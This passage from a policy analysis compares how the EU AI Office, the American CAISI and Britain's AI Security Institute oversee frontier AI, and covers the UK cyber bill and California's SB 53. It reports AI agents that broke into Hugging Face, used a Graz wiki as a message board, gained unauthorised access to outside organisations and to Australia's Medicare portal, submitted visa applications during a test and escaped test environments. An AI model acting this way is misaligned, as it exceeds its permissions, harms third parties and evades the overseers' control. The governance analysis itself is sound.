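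*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains how the powers over model developers escalate in three steps. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents. If those are not enough, Article 92 lets it test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. Article 93 lets it order a developer to reduce a risk and, in an extreme case, to withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that a false answer or a refusal to give access can itself lead to a fine.

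Little of this comes from product-safety law. Christoph compares the binding commitments to a procedure in EU competition law, where the Commission has long investigated and fined large companies itself. He finds the closest precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. So the frontier rules did reuse some European experience, but much of it came from policing big companies rather than checking high-risk products.

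### What the Commission can change without a new law

Caputo objected that computing thresholds go out of date while the law stays the same. Article 51(3) of the AI Act partly addresses this by having the Commission adjust the threshold for systemic risk as technology changes. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a duty, so the Commission can't leave an obsolete threshold in place.

Under Article 52, the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers, according to the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. It judges the model against criteria in an annex, such as its abilities and its number of users, and it can amend those criteria. A reasoning model trained with too little computation to meet the threshold could therefore still face the heavier duties.

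The Commission can also adjust the list of high-risk uses, but less freely. Article 7 lets it add a use only within areas that the Act already lists, such as employment and education, and only if the use is at least as risky as those on the list. The Commission could add a new kind of hiring software, but not "training a model that deceives its testers", because training a model isn't a use in any of those areas. Adding to the list of banned uses requires new legislation, which is why the ban on AI systems that make non-consensual sexual images had to go into the Omnibus.

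Parliament and the national governments can block changes to the thresholds and lists, normally within three months. Even with that wait, changing them this way is much faster than amending the Act. European officials also have express permission to make these changes, which the American EPA lacked when it tried to raise its permit threshold for greenhouse gases.

### Enforcement since August 2026

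The Commission's powers over model developers began on 2 August, shortly after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao (高), 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. The two accounts are consistent if OpenAI notified the EU after the blog post appeared.

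On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests, each titled "Simple request for information". The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv she wanted to know how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

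It left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. This is a sensible way to save staff time, but a misleading answer in an informal conversation doesn't carry the same risk of a fine as a misleading answer to a formal request.

There were more incidents in September. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and it filed an incident report with the Commission. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The next day a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who describes these events, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls in connection with particular incidents.

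ENISA is the most interesting example in the September record of existing capacity being reused. It was founded in 2004 to work on computer security, and it was testing frontier models less than six weeks after the new powers began. Unlike hiring audits, computer security overlaps with one of the main dangers of these models.

In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, with which it had been talking informally, about cyberattacks by AI systems that got out of control, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), published on 9 October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews. The Anthropic case concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

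In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. These seem to be the latest steps. As of early December there were no reports that the Commission had ordered changes to a model or fined its developer.

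By the earlier test of adequate oversight, the EU has made good progress on finding out what developers are doing, and it has the legal power to make them change what they are doing. It has not yet shown that its staff can judge whether a model is dangerous. A group of organisations including The Future Society raised this problem in an open letter that Uuk describes. They urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

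Four months is a short time for such work. Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first cases under the Digital Services Act within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. Fines may come late under the AI Act too. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, draft procedural rules would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine and let six kinds of investigative step restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would keep slow investigations from running out of time, but it does little about a dangerous model that its developer will replace within months.

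### Does the Act apply to a model that escapes a test?

The October investigation raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Lawyers cited by Constantin think the Act's research exemption also exempts testing.

Article 2 applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models", as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, and it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Inspectors can wait until a manufacturer sells a lift, because a prototype in a factory can't hurt the public, but a frontier model can attack another company while its developer is still testing it.

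The Commission has arguments too. According to its *Article 52* summary, a developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold, which can happen before release. The Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them and protect them against cyberattack, and it would be odd if an accident during such a test fell outside the law. The exemption is also harder to apply to a model already on sale in Europe, so the lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that its developer has never released.

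If a court agrees with the lawyers, the gap will result directly from building frontier rules on product law. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that laws about uses would miss dangers inside a developer's own operations. Although the EU wrote rules about models, they may miss these dangers too because they kept the older law's starting point.

### What happened to the original part

The rules for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, the same day as the Commission's powers over developers. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline. It postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

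The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 because, it said, the technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were not ready. Companies in a product-safety system depend on such standards to know what they must do, so late standards delay the rest of the system. The proposal came well before the summer's incidents, so the timing does not suggest that frontier AI pushed out the older work.

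National authorities were late as well. Each of the 27 member states was supposed to name a single contact point for AI supervision by August 2025. By March 2026 only eight had told the Commission they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao. In much of Europe, then, no counterpart of the hiring office was ready to be redirected to new work.

However, the EU is still developing the Act's older rules about uses. In November 2026 the AI Office published a draft template for fundamental rights impact assessments, developed with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Starting in December 2027, certain organisations will have to complete an assessment before they use a high-risk system. Uuk reports that the Commission will take comments on the template until 15 January 2027 and later turn it into an automated tool. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual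 sexual images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, adding to the list of prohibited uses before the high-risk rules apply.

### Shared staff, money and experts

The two parts of the Act share an office. According to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36, and the difference may just be a few people joining or leaving. About half of the office therefore works in other teams, and some of its work is promotional, such as helping European AI companies find customers. A similar mix of promotion and regulation led Congress to split up the Atomic Energy Commission.

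The teams are separate, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would advise, so an expert on model sabotage doesn't have to interrupt a test to edit the rights template. But the teams still answer to the same leadership and draw on the same budget, so every post that goes to compliance is unavailable to safety. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two teams in 2027, according to Politis, though Soares notes that extra posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

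Even with all 40, the two teams would have about 110 people. Christoph cites a report in which Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to oversee general-purpose models. He also warns that the office's new responsibility for some AI systems makes the shortage worse. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

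An official can see at once whether a company has published the required summary of its training data, but it takes an expert to judge whether a model could break out of its test environment. The multitask model predicts that an office with both jobs will do more of the easier one. So far, the first requests for information don't clearly show this. The copyright requests went to more than 30 companies, but the October and November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about safety incidents. Those incidents were in the news, however, and Tirole's account of mission substitution suggests that the office's attention could shift once the coverage fades.

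The AI Office and national authorities can share expertise more easily than staff, and the Commission recruited a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts to advise both. The panel's fields, as listed by the Commission, lean heavily towards frontier models and include cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argued in 2019 for joining near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Charlotte Stix, who made the case for "second-best tools" with Maas, is a member. A national inspector of hiring software can ask the panel for help, but might find few members who specialise in employment discrimination.

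Channels for information also serve both parts of the Act. The AI Office opened one for complaints from the public, another for whistleblowers, and a third for companies that build products on someone else's model. The 2021 proposal included a duty to report serious incidents for high-risk systems, and negotiators later added a similar duty for models with systemic risk. OpenAI's report on the Graz wiki suggests that this part of the older design transferred well.

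No published figures show how many hours the AI Office spends on each kind of work. The new posts and wider duties make some competition for time likely, but there is no sign yet of a decline like the one in the US Coast Guard's older work after 2001.

### Did the older law help?

On a favourable reading, extending the law about uses was easier than passing a new law on frontier models would have been. Normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation. It would have had to start a separate bill after ChatGPT's release, take it through consultation and drafting, and then keep support for it through the European elections of June 2024 and growing opposition to regulation. Such a bill might have failed, as did the law on liability for harm caused by AI that the Commission proposed in September 2022. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw that proposal because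 it saw no prospect of agreement.

Adding the model rules to an existing bill may also have helped overcome opposition. When France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for models, they had already spent more than two years on the whole package, and blocking the model rules could have meant losing all of it. If the model rules had been a separate bill, the three countries could have voted against it without endangering the rest.

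On the other reading, the useful part of the Act, its rules for frontier models, was new and could have passed alone. These rules don't rely on the list of high-risk uses, the CE mark or national inspectors. When legislators postponed the high-risk rules, the powers over models still took effect on schedule. California passed a frontier law, SB 53, without attaching it to a law about hiring or credit, a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047. Building on product law may also have left a damaging gap in how the frontier rules cover models before release.

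The first reading better fits how the rules passed, and the second better fits how they work. Adding model rules to a live bill probably saved time. Even so, it took 38 months from Parliament's vote in June 2023 to reach enforceable powers, slightly longer than the 36 months allowed for a new body in the invented comparison. The older law contributed much less to enforcement, partly because it had barely begun to operate. In 2023 the EU had no AI Office and no inspectors with years of practice auditing high-risk systems. The Act is therefore good evidence that legislators can redirect a bill, but weak evidence about redirecting an established regulator.

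Records of the 2023 negotiations could help show how much it mattered that the model rules were added to an existing bill. If governments gave way on those rules in return for concessions elsewhere, such as looser limits on police use of facial recognition, a separate law would have been much harder to pass. If they gave way because the model rules had become milder, a separate law might have won the same votes.

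The Commission built the AI Office in 2024 largely by reorganising the directorate that already handled AI policy, under the same director. Personnel records would show how many members of the office's safety team had worked there on high-risk uses. If many had, the earlier work on regulating uses supplied staff as well as a legal framework. A team recruited almost entirely from universities, AI companies and safety organisations would be essentially new, apart from its place in the reorganised directorate.

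A court ruling on the research exemption would show how much the AI Act's origins in product law limit its ability to regulate frontier models. Another test will come after December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin and companies across Europe start asking how to comply. If the AI Office then moves people from evaluating models to answering those questions, regulating frontier models through a broader law will have taken away some of the attention they need.

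## Government AI testing institutes in Britain and the United States

The EU's AI Office has legal power over frontier developers but few people who can judge whether a model is dangerous. By contrast, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 that would hire people to test the most capable models, but neither gave its institute any power over the companies that made them. Both governments have since removed "safety" from their institutes' names, and the United States has renamed its institute twice.

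A government can redirect an institute like these without amending a statute, and no employers or auditors have built their own work around its rules. It should therefore be easy to direct such an institute toward catastrophic risk, and just as easy to direct it away. Because both institutes were concerned with dangerous models from the beginning, their history mostly tests how easily they can be directed away.

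### How the American institute became CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that let the institute's staff test major new models before and after release.

President Trump took office in January 2025, and Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left the next month. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) calls the renaming more than cosmetic because the emphasis moved from safety towards standards and innovation.

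The work changed less than Lutnick's complaint suggested. CAISI stayed in NIST and kept making voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick told it to test for demonstrable risks, such as AI help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Its new tasks included checking AI systems from rival countries for security flaws and resisting foreign regulation that would burden American companies. In September 2025 it published tests of DeepSeek's models, which its staff found less capable and easier to hijack than leading American models.

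The changes in 2025 therefore did little to set back work on bioweapons, since the new US administration counted that danger as a matter of national security. They were a bigger setback for work on loss of control of AI systems, because the evidence for that danger still came mainly from artificial experiments, which made it harder to call demonstrable.

The institute would count as a survivor under the criteria in Lewis's study of American agencies, because its location stayed the same even though its name and some of its functions changed. Its odds of surviving had been poor, because no statute protected it and a president of the other party had taken office.

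### A new name, no permanent director and no published reports

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Officials hired one in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. News of his departure came on 20 July, the same month that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

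In June, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which gave an important new testing job mainly to national security officials instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the process. A small group of these officials designs a secret test of models' cyberattack abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, has authority to set the standard and decide which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, can use them.

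The federation mainly objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It suggests that research centres already working for the Defense Department should assess the models too. It also wants NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to publish the criteria for trusted partners, which would give NIST a public role in the scheme.

By August, CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. By 12 October, news reports were calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The table lists the new names separately from the other changes.

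| | From AI Safety Institute to CAISI, 2025 | From CAISI to CAISSI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" went, and "standards" and "innovation" came in | "Super intelligence" replaced "AI" |
| Tasks | Tests for cyber and weapons risks continued, and foreign models became a priority | No known change came with the name, but security agencies took the lead on secret cyber tests |
| Staff | Remained in NIST | Departures, and a reported plan to move three senior officials |
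| Leadership | The first director left four months before the renaming | One director fired, one resigned, and no permanent successor |
| Publication | Continued | Stopped by August |

Renaming the institutes had little effect. The serious losses of 2026 began before the press reported the new name, and they would have mattered just as much under the old name.

Several explanations for the missing reports fit the dates. The centre had no permanent director, so perhaps nobody was willing to approve a report that embarrassed a large company. Staff may have done more secret work after the June order. Or the White House may have wanted to see results first, since two of its officials had reportedly been helping to run the centre since the spring.

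### Closer to the White House

The claim about the two officials comes from a story in The Information, which Reuters summarised on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage the centre. The administration now planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

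Four weeks later, two former officials told the Associated Press that people at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both stories rely on anonymous sources, and neither confirms that the three officials had formally moved.

Critics fear that the administration could mute findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think the centre might gain prominence and perhaps money, which it needs, since its $10 million a year is about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Both sides could be right. A tester who finds that a model can break into power stations would reach the president's advisers faster from an office near them. But if those advisers preferred to ignore the finding, the public would probably not hear of it as long as the centre publishes nothing. The Associated Press contrasts this with American road safety officials, who crash-test cars and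 publish the data.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and backing. This is surprising because the centre tests OpenAI's models, and theories of policy feedback predict that a programme's defenders will come from the people it helps. OpenAI may value a skilled tester that cannot fine it, or prefer one federal body to many state regulators. OpenAI might stop supporting the centre if it gained the power to block a model's release.

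### The Super Intelligence Force

In October Trump also created a body beside CAISSI, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs this task force of senior officials. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It has 120 days from then, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle advanced AI.

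The task force commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. It will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Control of AI systems had fitted CAISI's instructions badly in 2025, but sixteen months later it was back on an official list. This may be partly because the task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test.

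Its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting such incidents. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of hacks, breaches and similar problems. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the safety pledge that AI executives signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding". Attendees at the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, and a month later the administration still had not said how it would check that companies kept the pledge.

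This is layering, since the president left CAISSI in place and put a new body next to it. The task force has leaders whom chief executives can't easily ignore, which CAISSI lacked. It will still need people who understand models, and CAISSI's staff are the obvious choice. Giving the reporting system to a defence official could mean those people learn of an incident second-hand, but companies may report more promptly to the Pentagon than to a small office in NIST.

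### What Britain dropped and what it kept

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in April 2023 with £100 million, largely to help Britain build and use large AI models. Soon afterwards the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He recalls in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that they told him the pace of progress surprised even them. The taskforce shifted its focus to safety, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute.

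The British institute was originally meant to study misuse, loss of control and harm to society, including biased outputs. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse. He said its work would otherwise stay the same.

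The institute's shift from bias to the gravest dangers is, on paper, what some people want for the hiring office. The shift was easy because the institute had never audited an employer or handled a complaint. When bias disappeared from its brief, no job applicant lost any protection, and no civil rights group could cite a legal duty to keep it there.

Kyle's promise of continuity has mostly held. The AI Security Institute still tests leading models before release, and has put more than £15 million into research grants. Some of its work on society has also continued, including a large study of how AI models persuade people and a 2026 test of whether they identify themselves as AI when asked. It still publishes research, including a recent study that found the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

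The British institute's leadership also changed in 2026. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, was interim director for a time. In September the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. It kept publishing reports despite these changes, so turnover alone probably doesn't explain the American institute's silence.

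Leung's career also fits Gailmard and Patty's model, in which expert officials accept lower pay if they get influence over something they care about. She advised the prime minister while helping to run the institute. An American director could not expect that kind of influence, because the job might last only a few days.

### Testing by invitation

The British institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say this arrangement has achieved a good deal. The institute's staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities and written Inspect, free testing software that other national institutes use, including the American one.

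In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had held back its latest model, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham was asked about it in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

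A seventeen-day delay matters more for the institute than it would for a social security reform, because the institute's purpose is to test models before the public can use them. The episode also shows that the institute needs goodwill from the US government as well as from the companies. A British law could require developers to hand over models, but a company in California would still have to choose between that law and its own government's wishes.

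Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should rely less on early access. They suggest that it help build a British industry of private AI testers and do more research in areas such as tracing what AI agents do. They admit that supporting an industry would need a political decision to widen its remit, and warn against stretching its technical staff too thin. A body that promotes testing companies while judging their methods would also have a conflict of interest, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

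### Whether the institute should become a regulator

After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Parliament began to ask whether voluntary arrangements were still enough. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, put that question to the AI minister in a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety, then from the developers and the institute, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

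The committee's first report from this inquiry, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. For example, the government has no legal power to see a model before release or to restrict one that looks dangerous, and developers have no general duty to report incidents. The committee also wants tighter controls on what companies do with models inside their own laboratories, an area where the EU's AI Act may fall short.

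Britain is nearly the reverse of the EU on the earlier test of adequate oversight. The institute's staff can judge whether a model is dangerous, but they can find out what a developer is doing only if it cooperates, and they can't make it do anything differently. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing when the institute and a company disagree about a risk.

One remedy, proposed by the campaign group ControlAI, would be to give the missing powers to the institute itself. This would be the quickest way to reuse its staff, and would keep two public bodies from competing for the same few specialists.

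*Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a policy paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, recommends an independent technical body without regulatory powers. Companies may share unreleased models more freely with researchers who can't fine them, and researchers who joined to study models may not want to spend their time preparing for court. The committee notes that the testing institute is not a regulator, attributes the institute's work to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and says both need protection. It also holds that the government, which is answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Being able to estimate how often a model helps with a weapon doesn't qualify testers to decide what rate is acceptable.

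Keeping the testers apart from a regulator would have a weakness too. If the regulator relied on the institute's findings, companies would soon know that being open with the institute could lead to an order from the regulator. If the regulator hired its own testers, it would have to recruit from the same small pool as the institute. A formal rule about what the institute may pass on would help, though companies and officials would certainly argue about it.

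The institute's freedom from legal duties also makes it harder for Parliament to question. In September the business committee complained, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, that the institute had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when members were away. The delay was minor, but a regulator with power over companies would need to be easier to question.

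### The letter of 29 November

Eleven days after the committee's report, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about AI companies that use AI to build their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day. The directors had found evidence that using AI this way was speeding up development, but were very unsure how far this would go. They believed, with the same caution, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" (transcript in Byrne, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

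The letter matters to the question of redirection mainly because of its subject, AI systems acting on their own. Many people who worried about this risk feared in 2025 that the institute's new name would push their concern aside, because "security" suggests hackers, terrorists and hostile states. Twenty-one months later, the directors of the renamed institute raised that concern with the prime minister.

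Burnham acted on the letter within a day, announcing a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asking the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). The latest budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and for cyber defence, including protecting schools and hospitals, so the institute will get only part of it. The government also promised to pass its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Burnham offered developers the institute's help with evaluation and asked them to be open about risks, but he did not announce a power to make them hand over a model.

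Setting standards is another new task for an institute that already tests models, funds research and advises ministers. It is much closer to that work than hiring audits would be, since people who test models know which tests are informative. But a company that disliked a proposed standard would have a reason to give the institute less access to its models.

### What survived the changes of aim

Testing for cyberattacks and weapons survived every change, at least until the Americans stopped publishing. This work counted as safety in 2023 and as security in 2025, so ministers could change the aim without replacing the staff. Work on bias did not fit the new description and ended. An AI office that wants its work to survive a change of government would do well to choose tasks that several governments could want for different reasons, much as Stix and Maas recommend for coalitions.

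The British and American institutes had almost the same legal footing, and neither had a statute to protect it. The British institute kept its staff, continued publishing and held the attention of three prime ministers from two parties, while the American one lost two directors in four months and then stopped communicating publicly. Money and political support are more likely to explain the difference than legal design, though a comparison of two institutes can't rule out many other explanations. It does show that a government can keep such an institute useful without a statute if it wants to, and that little stops a less interested government from letting it decline.

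The ease of these changes does not show that the hiring office could be redirected as easily, because it would have to keep checking audits unless legislators changed the law. The institutes have no such duty, which makes them easier to redirect but also harder to hold to account. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation with the dangerous details removed. Critics could then at least see whether the centre's move towards the White House had changed its findings.

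## Older regulators and laws given frontier AI duties

Britain's AI Security Institute can judge whether a model is dangerous but can't require anyone to hand one over. Many older public bodies routinely collect reports, send inspectors and fine companies, but few of their staff have ever tested a frontier model. California and New York have given frontier AI duties to agencies of this kind, and Britain is trying to do something similar through a cybersecurity bill. Colorado might have built on its AI discrimination law, but legislators replaced it with a weaker one.

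### Britain's cybersecurity bill

British regulations from 2018 require companies that run essential services to protect their computer networks and report serious incidents. They cover energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some online services. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update them. In a July 2026 debate published by Westminster Brief, the government said the regulations were meant to keep the lights on, the taps running and the health service safe.

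Under the bill, a company would have to send a short notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. The company would send both to its regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's computer security experts. It would also have to report significant security breaches that had not yet interrupted a service.

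Some politicians wanted the bill to cover AI failures well before the government did. In February the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that reports should flag any new kind of failure involving machine learning, even if someone had prevented the harm, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel wanted ministers to have a "kill switch" for data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk, Computer Weekly reported. The campaign group ControlAI backed the idea. Sobel also wanted official reports on AI emergencies to consider systems that could escape human oversight, according to UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones proposed amendments that referred to inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute, according to a UK Parliament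 list.

Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by early September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the government might use the bill to deal with cyberattacks by AI and loss of control. He gave near-miss reporting as an example in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). Officials warned in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that a major incident involving AI agents could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle.

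The government proposed its own clause a week later. It would help officials find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes much wider powers. On Smith's reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order developers to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. Both accounts can be right, because officials may need to inspect a model to learn why it caused an incident.

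The link to the older regulations is the idea of a critical supplier. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre used a model, both the model and its developer could come within the bill's scope. Regulators could then reach a developer in California that has no other connection with British infrastructure. But this authority depends on the model having a British customer, so it might not cover a model that its developer had never released.

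The reporting duty could also miss incidents. If an escaped model broke into a hospital and a small publisher, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the publisher probably would not, even if the model had done the same thing to each.

### Objections to the British clause

Smith's first complaint is that the clause would get too little scrutiny. The government introduced it at the last stage for substantial amendments in the Lords, and Smith expected a single day's debate to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs also had an opportunity to look at it when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, but that is still little time to consider a power over some of the world's largest companies.

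The second is that Britain depends on foreign models, including for cyber defence, and regulation might make developers hold them back. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law when those releases came out, so the 7 per cent can't measure the effect of one, but it does suggest that companies are willing to make British customers wait.

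The security industry worried more about whether the rules would work. Carla Baker of Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". She added that an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal had taken months to come to light. A 24-hour deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have made no difference during those months. Baker therefore wants companies to monitor agents while they run. Her employer sells security products and could gain from such a requirement, but her point about the deadline is sound.

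Ministers have left much of the detail to secondary legislation, which they will write after consulting the industry. This gives them the flexibility that Winter and Bullock wanted for defining frontier models. But even if the bill passes, ministers will still have to decide which developers must report and what counts as a near miss.

As of 5 December the bill was not yet law. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' latest amendments on 7 December.

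The cyber agencies would bring useful experience to the new work. In two pilot programmes, officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, according to Narayan. People who have done this know what the models can do to a computer network, but they may know much less about whether a model is deceiving its developer, and would need the AI Security Institute for that. The two organisations are already planning with the department for digital policy how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.

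### California's emergency office

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

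An earlier draft sent the reports to the attorney general. The statute doesn't explain the change, but the emergency office was a natural choice. It runs a warning centre that takes reports of chemical spills day and night, and it houses the state's cybersecurity centre. It had no laboratory for testing models, but a 2024 law had already required it to study how generative AI might threaten critical infrastructure, including through events with mass casualties.

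Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This gives California some information about what happens before a model reaches customers. The EU may not get that information if a court accepts the broad reading of the AI Act's research exemption.

The definition of an incident is much narrower. It has four parts:

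- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
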